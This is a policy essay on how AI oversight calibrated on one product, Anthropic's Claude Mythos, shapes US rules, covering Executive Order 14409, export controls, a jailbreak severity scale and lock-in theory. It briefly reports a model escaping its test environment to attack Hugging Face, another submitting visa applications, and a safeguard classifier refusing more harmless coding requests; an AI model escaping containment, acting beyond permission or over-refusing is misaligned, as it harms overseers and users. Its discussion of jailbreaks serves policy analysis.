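# How calibrating oversight on a single vendor's product shapes later AI rules

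## What it means to calibrate oversight on one product

Calibrating oversight means setting a rule's numbers, tests and requirements by looking at how actual products behave. Officials who oversee an established industry can look at many products, but those who face a new kind of product may have only one, from one company, and they often want a rule in force before a second arrives. The product they base the rule on is its reference product. Its design reflects one firm's choice among several possible designs, and that firm's assumptions about who would use the product and what could go wrong. Those choices may then stay in the rules that later products must meet.

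The current case concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a defence of the American developer Anthropic by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company held back one such model, Claude Mythos, for four months. On 2 June 2026 the president issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which instructs federal agencies to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

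### Four things a rule can take from a product

A regulator can use a reference product to decide which risk a rule covers, at what threshold the rule applies, how officials run the test, and which safeguards they accept as adequate.

When a product alarms people for one reason, the rule that follows tends to address that risk. Under the order, agencies must build a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was.

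*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), which reports on a workshop of American regulators and researchers, describes two ways to set the threshold. Officials can decide how much risk is acceptable and work back to a number, or they can adopt the level that known technology already achieves. The US Clean Water Act explicitly takes the second approach. Its strictest limits on industrial discharge reflect what a plant would release if it used the best technology its industry can afford. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that Congress intended these limits to be based on "the performance of the single best-performing plant in an ...". The Environmental Protection Agency chooses that plant from a whole field, and the statute requires it to consider the age of equipment, the process in use and the cost of cutting discharge. The regulator of a new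 product has no others to compare it with.

The test reflects more of the product's design, since someone has to decide who gets access, at what stage and for how long. Developers who volunteer under the American order give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". That schedule suits staged release, in which a developer gives selected users access first and everyone else later. It suits open-weight models less well, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and a partner who received the files early could copy them.

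Of the reference product's features, its safeguards shape later rules the most. If it has a safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones, the obvious rule is that the next product must have one too. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give the comparable example of requiring image generators to carry filters against intimate images of real people. Such a rule governs how the technology is configured, whereas a liability rule would address the harm directly. Two firms that offer nominally the same safeguard may also build it differently. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, found such differences in two mechanisms across four vendors, and concluded that regulators would have to work out such a rule separately for each architecture.

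### The one-example problem

The maker of a hypothetical AI product, A, keeps the model's weights closed, meaning that the parameters never leave the company's own computers. It also runs a safeguard classifier and releases the model in stages. The regulator watches A for a while and judges it safe, but that judgment doesn't show which of the three features made it safe.

A rule could require any combination of the three features, including none, which makes eight possible rules, and product A satisfies all of them. Product B also has closed weights and a classifier, but its maker opens it to everyone on the first day. In the table, a rule "fits" if it admits every product that proved safe and bars every product that proved unsafe.

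| What the rule requires | A proves safe | A and B both prove safe | A proves safe, B unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fits | fits | fails |
| Closed weights | fits | fits | fails |
| Classifier | fits | fits | fails |
| Staged release | fits | fails | fits |
| Closed weights and classifier | fits | fits | fails |
| Closed weights and staged release | fits | fails | fits |
| Classifier and staged release | fits | fails | fits |
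| All three | fits | fails | fits |

Either result for B halves the list. If B is safe, the regulator can drop staged release, though nobody yet knows whether closed weights or the classifier made it safe. If B is unsafe, staged release has to stay, but it may or may not have been enough alone.

With *n* features there are 2ⁿ rules of this kind, and the regulator needs *n* more products, each differing from A in a single feature, to narrow them to one. Ten features mean 1,024 rules and ten more products. The problem is harder if the regulator also considers rules with alternatives, such as closed weights *or* a classifier. Three features then allow 256 different rules, and A alone narrows them only to 128.

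Real products also seldom differ in only one feature. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, and once the files are public, the developer has no later stage of release to hold back. Suppose A and B have both proved safe, and then product C, with open weights, no working classifier and no staging, proves unsafe. Of the four remaining rules, C eliminates only the one that requires nothing. The regulator learns that closed weights or the classifier mattered, but not which. Meanwhile, a developer who had made an open-weight model safe in another way, perhaps by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, would fail every requirement that officials could have drawn from A.

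Officials also can't tell from one product where to set a threshold. Suppose model A scores 70 out of 100 on a hacking test, and officials want to review any model that is as worrying as A. A threshold of 70 would catch A, but so would a threshold of 40. Participants in Coglianese and colleagues' workshop pointed out that setting a good numerical threshold depends on knowing the dose-response relationship, or how much harm follows from each level of the thing measured. Testing one product gives officials only one data point for estimating that relationship.

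A cautious regulator will reasonably be inclined to require all three features, because omitting the one that mattered could be disastrous. Several of the participants whose views Coglianese and colleagues summarised thought that detailed design rules might be the better choice where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. A's maker also has no reason to object, because A already complies. The firms that the requirement would burden have no product yet and may not even exist, so they are not there to object.

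The weak point is the phrase "known to work well". Regulators can measure smokestack emissions, but they have to predict rare catastrophes, and the judgment that A is safe is partly such a prediction. One workshop participant worried that predictive models invite "legitimate self-delusion" among the firms that submit them.

### Design standards and performance standards

How much of A remains in the rule depends heavily on the rule's form. A design standard specifies how a product must be built, while a performance standard specifies what result it must achieve. "The model must have a safeguard classifier" is a design standard. "The model must withstand a given set of attempts to extract dangerous instructions" is a performance standard, which a developer could meet with a classifier, different training or something nobody has thought of yet.

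In practice, regulators choose from a spectrum of rules that leave companies more or less discretion. A rule that trackside plants must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility" leaves a railway plenty of discretion, and a rule that they must stay three feet from the track leaves it much less, although both are performance standards. *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* separates two questions that this spectrum combines, which are whether a rule commands means or ends and whether it targets one contributor to a problem or the problem itself. A required classifier is a means that targets one contributor. Liability for any serious harm that a model causes would command an end and target the problem itself, and it would carry over almost nothing from the first product.

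Official policy favours performance standards. American agencies have been under a presidential order since the early 1990s to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments are to do the same with product rules "wherever appropriate". When Coglianese and colleagues wrote, several of their participants thought performance standards were better in the vast majority of cases, but the group conceded that hardly anyone had measured whether they were.

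A performance standard can also restrict design through the test used to show compliance. The workshop's example was a nuclear plant that must reach a certain level of safety, but must demonstrate it with a modelling method that the regulator prescribes in detail. In practice, that method constrains the operator's choices, even though the standard itself leaves them open. An AI rule could have the same effect if officials wrote the test around A's interface or the way A's classifier responds to an attack.

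Some regulators soften a design standard with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the prescribed design if it can show comparable performance. But participants at the workshop observed that the level of performance behind a prescriptive rule may be unknown and unexamined. If officials required a classifier because A had one, and never measured how much protection it gave, a rival has no figure to match.

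A rule that names a technique can cover too little as well as too much. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targets recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to induce random mutations, which gave them commercially useful crops that fall outside the law's definition but may carry equal or greater risks. Wang and colleagues would still allow a technology-specific rule where a neutral rule is impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits exceed the costs. They consider catastrophic misuse of general-purpose AI a candidate for such a rule.

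### Calibration and capture

A rule can look like the leading firm's product because the firm wrote it, as people tend to suspect, or because officials calibrated the rule on that product. Regulatory capture is the steering of a rule or regulator towards the interests of the regulated firms. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) applies the term only where the industry meant to pull regulation away from the public interest and acted to do so. Calibration doesn't require the industry to intend or do anything, since an official with a deadline and only one product to examine can copy its features into a rule without any contact with its maker.

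The maker still gains, because its rivals must now resemble it. Carpenter and Moss argue that such a gain proves very little, since bureaucratic drift, coincidence, an honest mistake or a sound rule could all produce it. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standards once they had paid to comply. He attributed this to the cost of compliance, which now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms would have behaved the same way because of inertia, the general difficulty of changing American policy or public support.

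They set a demanding standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An 1892 letter that scholars have cited ever since as evidence of capture does not meet this standard, because it contains only a forecast by an interested party. In it, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that supervised the railroads would in time come to share their view.

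The distinction matters because limits on lobbying would not fix a rule that officials copied from the only product available, while a second product or a better test might. Officials can also copy a product's feature into a rule innocently, and the firm that benefits can then lobby to keep it there.

### Three tests of lock-in

Lock-in is the stage at which those able to reverse an earlier choice are unwilling to accept the expense or disruption of doing so. A resemblance between a rule and the product it was first calibrated on is not enough to establish lock-in. The evidence has to meet three tests.

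1. **Presence:** the rule contains a feature of the first product.
2. **Burden:** that feature burdens a different design without a matching gain in safety.
3. **Persistence:** the feature outlasts the reasons for it.

Presence should be easy to check when people can read the rule, but they largely cannot read the one under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders can see that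 the order concerns cyber capabilities and assumes a period of early access, but not which model's scores, if any, were used to set the threshold.

Judging burden requires comparing designs. A Clean Water Act limit has presence because it is based on one plant's performance, but it only caps the amount of pollutant discharged, so a plant with different machinery can comply too. A rule that required closed weights would shut out every open-weight developer. Whether it would meet this test depends on whether users can strip the protections from an open-weight model and do serious damage with it. If they can, the burden has a safety benefit. Similarly, under the World Trade Organization's agreement, a product rule may not restrict trade more than necessary to meet a legitimate objective, such as national security or human health.

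The same agreement also addresses persistence. Governments may not keep a product rule once the circumstances behind it have gone, or once a less restrictive measure would deal with the new circumstances. A requirement's age alone is therefore not evidence of lock-in, because a regulator may have reviewed it and found the danger still there. Lock-in shows when a requirement stays after its reason has gone, and finding such a case takes years of later products and revisions. Executive Order 14409 was six months old in December 2026, too recent to test for lock-in this way.

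## From Claude Mythos to a federal testing framework

Executive Order 14409 came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Over the following months, much of Anthropic's release plan appeared in federal practice. It is harder to tell how much officials took from Anthropic and how much they would have arrived at anyway.

### A model for invited users

News of Mythos got out in March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing it, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use an unreleased version, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing, leveraging its powerful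 Mythos model* (2026) put their number at more than 40. It also reported that, according to Anthropic, the company had not originally trained Mythos for security work, though the model turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software.

Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year and wanted defenders to strengthen critical systems. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of significant vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and it committed $100 million in usage credits to the project. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the invite-only release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Because the practice was new and specific to one firm, its influence on later rules is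 easier to trace than that of a practice the whole industry shares.

Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos, and the administration stopped it. *Locked Down*, an early August essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht on the government's growing control over AI, mentions the objection as part of a pattern. No statute gave officials a say over who could use the model, but they let developers know that they wanted to be involved. The developers went along, partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own products had begun to alarm them.

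On his first day in office, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, which asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and to report on those with potential military uses. By early May 2026, however, his staff were considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans the week before, even though the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute.

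On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements allow officials to test models before and after release, and that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk reported that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024 and since renegotiated to suit the new administration. Five developers had agreed to government testing before the president signed anything.

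### The order, late and shorter

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He had reportedly heard beforehand from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

An earlier outline had given the government 90 days with each covered model. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave it up to 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). It isn't clear that the postponement caused the cut. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony. If that was the draft Trump had refused,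 twelve days of argument changed the text very little. Leicht credits Sacks with a marginal delay and a shorter review period.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development would count as a covered frontier model, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get access to it after the government. The section also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

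### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The directive barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief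 executive had resisted.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its own tests showed that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results that had caused the alarm. Anthropic still trained a new safeguard classifier, working closely with the government, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. With the new classifier, Fable 5 refused more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

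After using export controls to force Anthropic's two models off the market, officials let them return by roughly the route the company had already chosen. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. Bove observed that the first step mirrored Anthropic's own strategy of starting with an exclusive group and widening access later.

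### GPT-5.6 and a framework few people have read

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the company instead announced a limited preview "for a small group of trusted partners", which it said the government had requested. It told the government who was taking part. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

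The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as proof that the programme is voluntary in name only. It argues that the export controls, imposed two weeks earlier, worked as a threat to every other developer. That is a reasonable reading of the dates, but OpenAI mentioned only a request in its statement, and the think tank is guessing at the company's motives. Whatever those motives were, OpenAI had meant to release its model to everyone and instead released it the way Anthropic had released Mythos, before the framework that might have required this existed.

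On 3 August a White House official said the framework was ready on time but gave few other details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and the official said talks now included "many more" companies. The next day, staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part in meetings where open-source models were discussed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document and that companies without an invitation had to guess what was in it.

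Later in August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in the programme but did not say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By October, the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The same three companies commented on the draft.

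### The September accord

Mythos had much less influence on Washington's next step. On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. In one of them, an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

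The accord commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

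On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Another Anthropic incident prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In early December, each of the six companies agreed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

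These commitments concern how a company governs itself. A firm could meet them with open or closed weights, and with or without a classifier. They look more like financial auditing than anything specific to Mythos, so the argument that oversight was calibrated on Anthropic's product depends mostly on the June order and what officials did that summer.

### Section 3 beside Anthropic's plan

The table lists the main provisions of section 3 and the part of Anthropic's product or plan that each one resembles. The last column gives any other possible explanation for the provision.

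| Section 3 of the order | Anthropic's product or plan | Another possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| The covered risk is advanced cyber capability | Mythos caused alarm by finding software flaws | GPT-5.5 had similar abilities by May |
| Government gets access up to 30 days before other partners | Anthropic already let CAISI test its models before release | OpenAI had agreed to such testing in 2024 too |
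| Trusted partners get early access | Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview first | No clear alternative |
| A classified benchmark sets the threshold | Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its cyber abilities | Unknown, since the benchmark is secret |

The order most closely resembles Glasswing in its treatment of trusted partners. It provides for government access to a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which implies a stage when some outsiders have the model and the public doesn't. Under the order, that stage is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which was also the purpose of Glasswing. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software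 flaws and the distribution of patches. Together, these provisions are close to a public version of Glasswing with smaller institutions added.

Officials kept the structure of Anthropic's plan but made one important change to how partners are chosen. Anthropic picked its own, while under the order a developer picks them in collaboration with the government.

Early government access is weaker evidence, because CAISI had been arranging it since 2024, long before Mythos was known. The focus on cyber capability falls in between. The Center for American Progress says Mythos triggered the order, and the timing fits. But a product can prompt a rule without being the standard it uses, just as a bridge collapse can lead to a law whose load limits aren't based on that bridge.

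Calibration in the strict sense would happen in the benchmark. Anthropic does use its own model as a unit of measurement, writing in its account of the Amazon report that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". If officials think in the same terms, the threshold may well be near Mythos's score, though nobody outside the process can check.

Section 3 covers capability, access and partners, but it doesn't require a model to have any safeguards. The protections it mentions, such as confidentiality and cybersecurity, apply to the government's access to a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have very different safeguards, so a threshold that measured only the model would treat them identically. The classifier became important later, when officials had to decide whether Fable 5 could return. If one firm's safeguard is becoming a federal expectation,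 this is happening through that decision and any later ones like it, which leave even less of a public record than an executive order does.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's own lesson from the export controls was that the industry had no agreed way to tell trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. Jailbreaks are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Without a shared standard, developers didn't know which to fix first, and governments didn't know when to act. On 30 June the company announced that it was drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

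| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes great skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

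The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem. The proposal, which Anthropic expected to revise as partners responded, gave no formula for combining the scores.

Each criterion matches an argument Anthropic had made in defence of Fable 5. The company had argued that weaker models could match the results in the Amazon report, which would score low on capability gain. It had stressed the difference between a narrow jailbreak and a "universal" one, which unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, and said nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. It had also argued that its classifiers mean successful jailbreaks take considerable effort and resources to produce. Under a scale like this, the finding that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks would probably have counted as minor.

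The criteria may still be sound, since someone with no stake in Anthropic would also want to know whether an attacker gains anything new and how easily. Amazon, which found the problem, is helping to write the scale. The criteria are also closer to a performance standard than to a design standard, because they measure the consequences of a failure regardless of what kind of barrier failed. A developer who had kept dangerous knowledge out of a model during training could do well on capability gain without a classifier.

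Unlike a fixed score on a hacking test, the capability criterion adjusts over time. It compares a jailbroken model with widely available tools, so the same jailbreak scores lower as those tools improve.

The assumptions about Anthropic's product are more visible in what a developer must do after scoring a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed their severity, and it was setting up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. These commitments presume that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user at once, while the maker of an open-weight model could publish a fix but couldn't make anyone who already had the files install it.

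Anthropic wrote that the framework and its own work with the government should become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry", which lawmakers should then codify and apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules are fair to firms that build the same kind of product, but if every developer had to patch within hours, those with hosted models could comply and those with open-weight models could not.

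### What open-weight developers could offer instead

Leicht makes a broader version of this point. By his account, Anthropic eventually got the administration to accept Fable 5 by explaining and demonstrating, over "agonising rounds of negotiation", what its classifiers could and couldn't do. He writes that this approach "will never work for open-source models", because users can train the guardrails out. More precisely, users could retrain a model to remove its built-in refusals, and could simply leave a separate classifier switched off. Leicht also doubts that limiting a model's abilities would work, because a capable actor could restore them with further training.

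The order of events fits Leicht's account. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier and CAISI tested it. But the only detailed account of that review comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present its safeguards as decisive. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said only that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had also promised government testers earlier access, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for government research. Any of these promises may have helped, and the classifier may have mattered less than Leicht supposes.

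The return of Mythos 5 further complicates his argument. Officials allowed Mythos 5 back first, though it had fewer safeguards, so a classifier as strong as Fable 5's can't have been a condition for every release. They seem to have accepted a restricted list of users instead. This weakens the claim that the government insists on one technique, but it doesn't help open-weight developers. Both measures require the developer to keep control of the model, so a developer who publishes the weights gives up both.

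Even so, Leicht himself expects the government to restrict powerful open-weight models because of the danger they pose, whatever Anthropic had built, so it would be too quick to conclude that one company's design is shutting out another without good reason. In his view, the hard questions merely arise first with open-weight models. Officials will soon ask closed developers what stops a paying customer from jailbreaking a model, or a thief from stealing it, and those developers will also have to answer in probabilities.

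He advises advocates of open weights to look for ways to separate dangerous capabilities from general ability so that nobody can easily train them back in, and to build tests that show whether the separation holds. A regulator who had examined only Anthropic's products would have no procedure for judging a model built this way. Calibrating oversight on Mythos could do real damage here, because if the separation worked, an open-weight model might be safe and still fail a review designed around a company that can switch its product off.

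### Was Mythos really the yardstick?

There is substantial evidence against that reading. The order names no company, product or architecture. It applies to "AI models", and a developer with an unusual design could in principle ask for a determination like anyone else. Agencies must develop and "maintain" the benchmarking process, so they have to keep it up to date.

Mythos was not the only such model for long. In early May, four weeks before Trump signed the order, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 was matching its capabilities. Officials who set a threshold over the summer could have looked at both, and CAISI had agreements that gave it access to models from three more developers. In June, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, but regulators could use a second model to avoid relying on Mythos alone, even if that model was less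 capable.

A second example is less useful, though, if it closely resembles the first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep the weights of their leading models private. Officials could learn a lot from comparing the three about where dangerous cyber capability begins, but not whether anything other than closed weights would contain it.

Anthropic was also unusually close to the drafting. By its own account, it worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order, starting about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. It dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. This access made it easy for Anthropic to convey its assumptions to officials, but it doesn't show that officials adopted them. The White House was also listening to Google and OpenAI in the same weeks.

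Calibration on Mythos therefore remains an inference. The inference is fairly strong for the trusted-partner stage, because the order followed a new practice within weeks and OpenAI then dropped a different plan to comply. It is little more than a guess for the threshold. The NSA's director could settle the threshold question by disclosing which models the agency tested before setting it, probably without revealing the threshold itself.

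Some officials seem aware of the danger. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the task force, told Curi that the worst thing would be to build a regulatory scheme on "a static set of knowledge". He was arguing against rigid legislation in general, but his warning also applies to a threshold based on a single spring's models. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish its work. It began by commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on biosecurity, the control of models and cybersecurity, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the task force's recommendations extend the testing framework to all three areas, the narrow focus on cyber risk will have lasted less than a year.

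## Why early rules persist

A narrow first rule does little harm if officials replace it within a year, but the longer it stays, the harder it is to replace. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. His model covers competing technologies and includes no regulator, but much of it also applies to rules.

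### Two technologies and a queue of adopters

In the model, technologies A and B do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each has to choose one and stay with it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each is worth more to a newcomer the more people have already adopted it.

Take an adopter who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be that person's basic payoffs from A and B, with *b* larger than *a*, and let *s* be the extra payoff from each earlier adopter. If *m* people have already adopted A and *n* have adopted B, then A is worth *a* + *sm* and B is worth *b* + *sn*. The newcomer chooses A when

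*a* + *sm* > *b* + *sn*, which is the same as *m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

So people who prefer B start choosing A once A's lead exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. Those who prefer A were already choosing it, so every later arrival adds to A's lead. A matching threshold applies when B leads.

Suppose everyone gets 12 from the technology they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. People give up their preferred technology once the other leads by more than (12 − 5)/2, or 3.5, adopters. If A has three adopters and B has none, A is worth 5 + 6 = 11 to someone who prefers B, so they still choose B for 12. If A gets a fourth adopter first, A is worth 13 to them, and no one adopts B from then on.

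Until one side gets four ahead, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Wherever the lead stands, seven arrivals in a row who prefer A would be enough to settle the race. The chance of that is only 1 in 128, but it never shrinks, so the race is practically certain to end if the queue is long enough. With these numbers, a race that starts level lasts sixteen arrivals on average.

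A head start changes the odds a great deal. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the race as the "gambler's ruin" problem from probability theory, whose standard formulas give these chances that A wins:

| A's head start | Half of arrivals prefer B | 60% of arrivals prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 63% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 65% |
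| 4 | 100% | 100% |

If A is three adopters ahead when B appears, it will probably win even though most people would rather have B.

An early version of the article, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), explains why small subsidies can't undo the result. A payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B when A leads by four, but the payment has to exceed 33 when A leads by twenty.

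### Who adopts a test?

Suppose A is a test regime that officials built around the first product, and B is one that would suit a wider range of designs. The adopters of either regime include assessors who train in it, laboratories that build test suites for it, companies that hire compliance staff for it, and legislatures that copy it into their own law. Officials who decide cases under the regime also set precedents, which make later cases quicker to decide.

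A state legislature that wanted to regulate open-weight models might well prefer B. But if it copies A, it gets trained assessors, working software and a stock of past decisions on the first day. The economic historian Paul David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likened an organisation's necessary information channels and codes to durable capital assets. An assessor's forms, checklists and vocabulary are assets of this kind, and they lose most of their value if the test changes.

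In Arthur's basic model, the two technologies start with equal numbers of adopters. But a rule based on the only product available has a head start, because it can gain adopters for years before anyone has reason to propose an alternative.

The comparison has other weaknesses. In the early version, Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if further adoption stops bringing gains. That could easily happen with a test, since the fiftieth trained assessor adds much less than the fifth. A regulator might then run two routes to approval side by side. Arthur's result also assumes an endless queue of adopters, whereas a test regime may have only a few dozen who matter. He also assumed that nobody owns or promotes either technology, but companies can lobby to keep or change a rule that affects them.

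The biggest difference between rules and keyboards is that a legislature can change a rule by decision. A parliament can order everyone to use a new test from 1 January, while no typist could make the whole world switch keyboards. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) concedes this in a footnote to *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, citing the British government's switch to the metric system. Markets might never have managed it, because each firm would have waited for the others. But he thinks such cases are modest, since going metric was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once. He doubts that governments will generally be willing or able to do the same where switching is expensive.

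### Why politics corrects slowly

Pierson uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step in one direction makes further steps the same way more likely. He takes four causes of this from Arthur's work, and a test regime could have all four: it is expensive to set up, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others use it, and people who expect it to last prepare for it, which helps it last.

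In his view, these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but a developer that thinks a safety test is badly designed cannot take its model to a rival regulator in the same country. A firm soon learns from lost sales that its product is poor, while a regulator may see no sign for years that its test is poor, particularly if the test is meant to prevent rare disasters.

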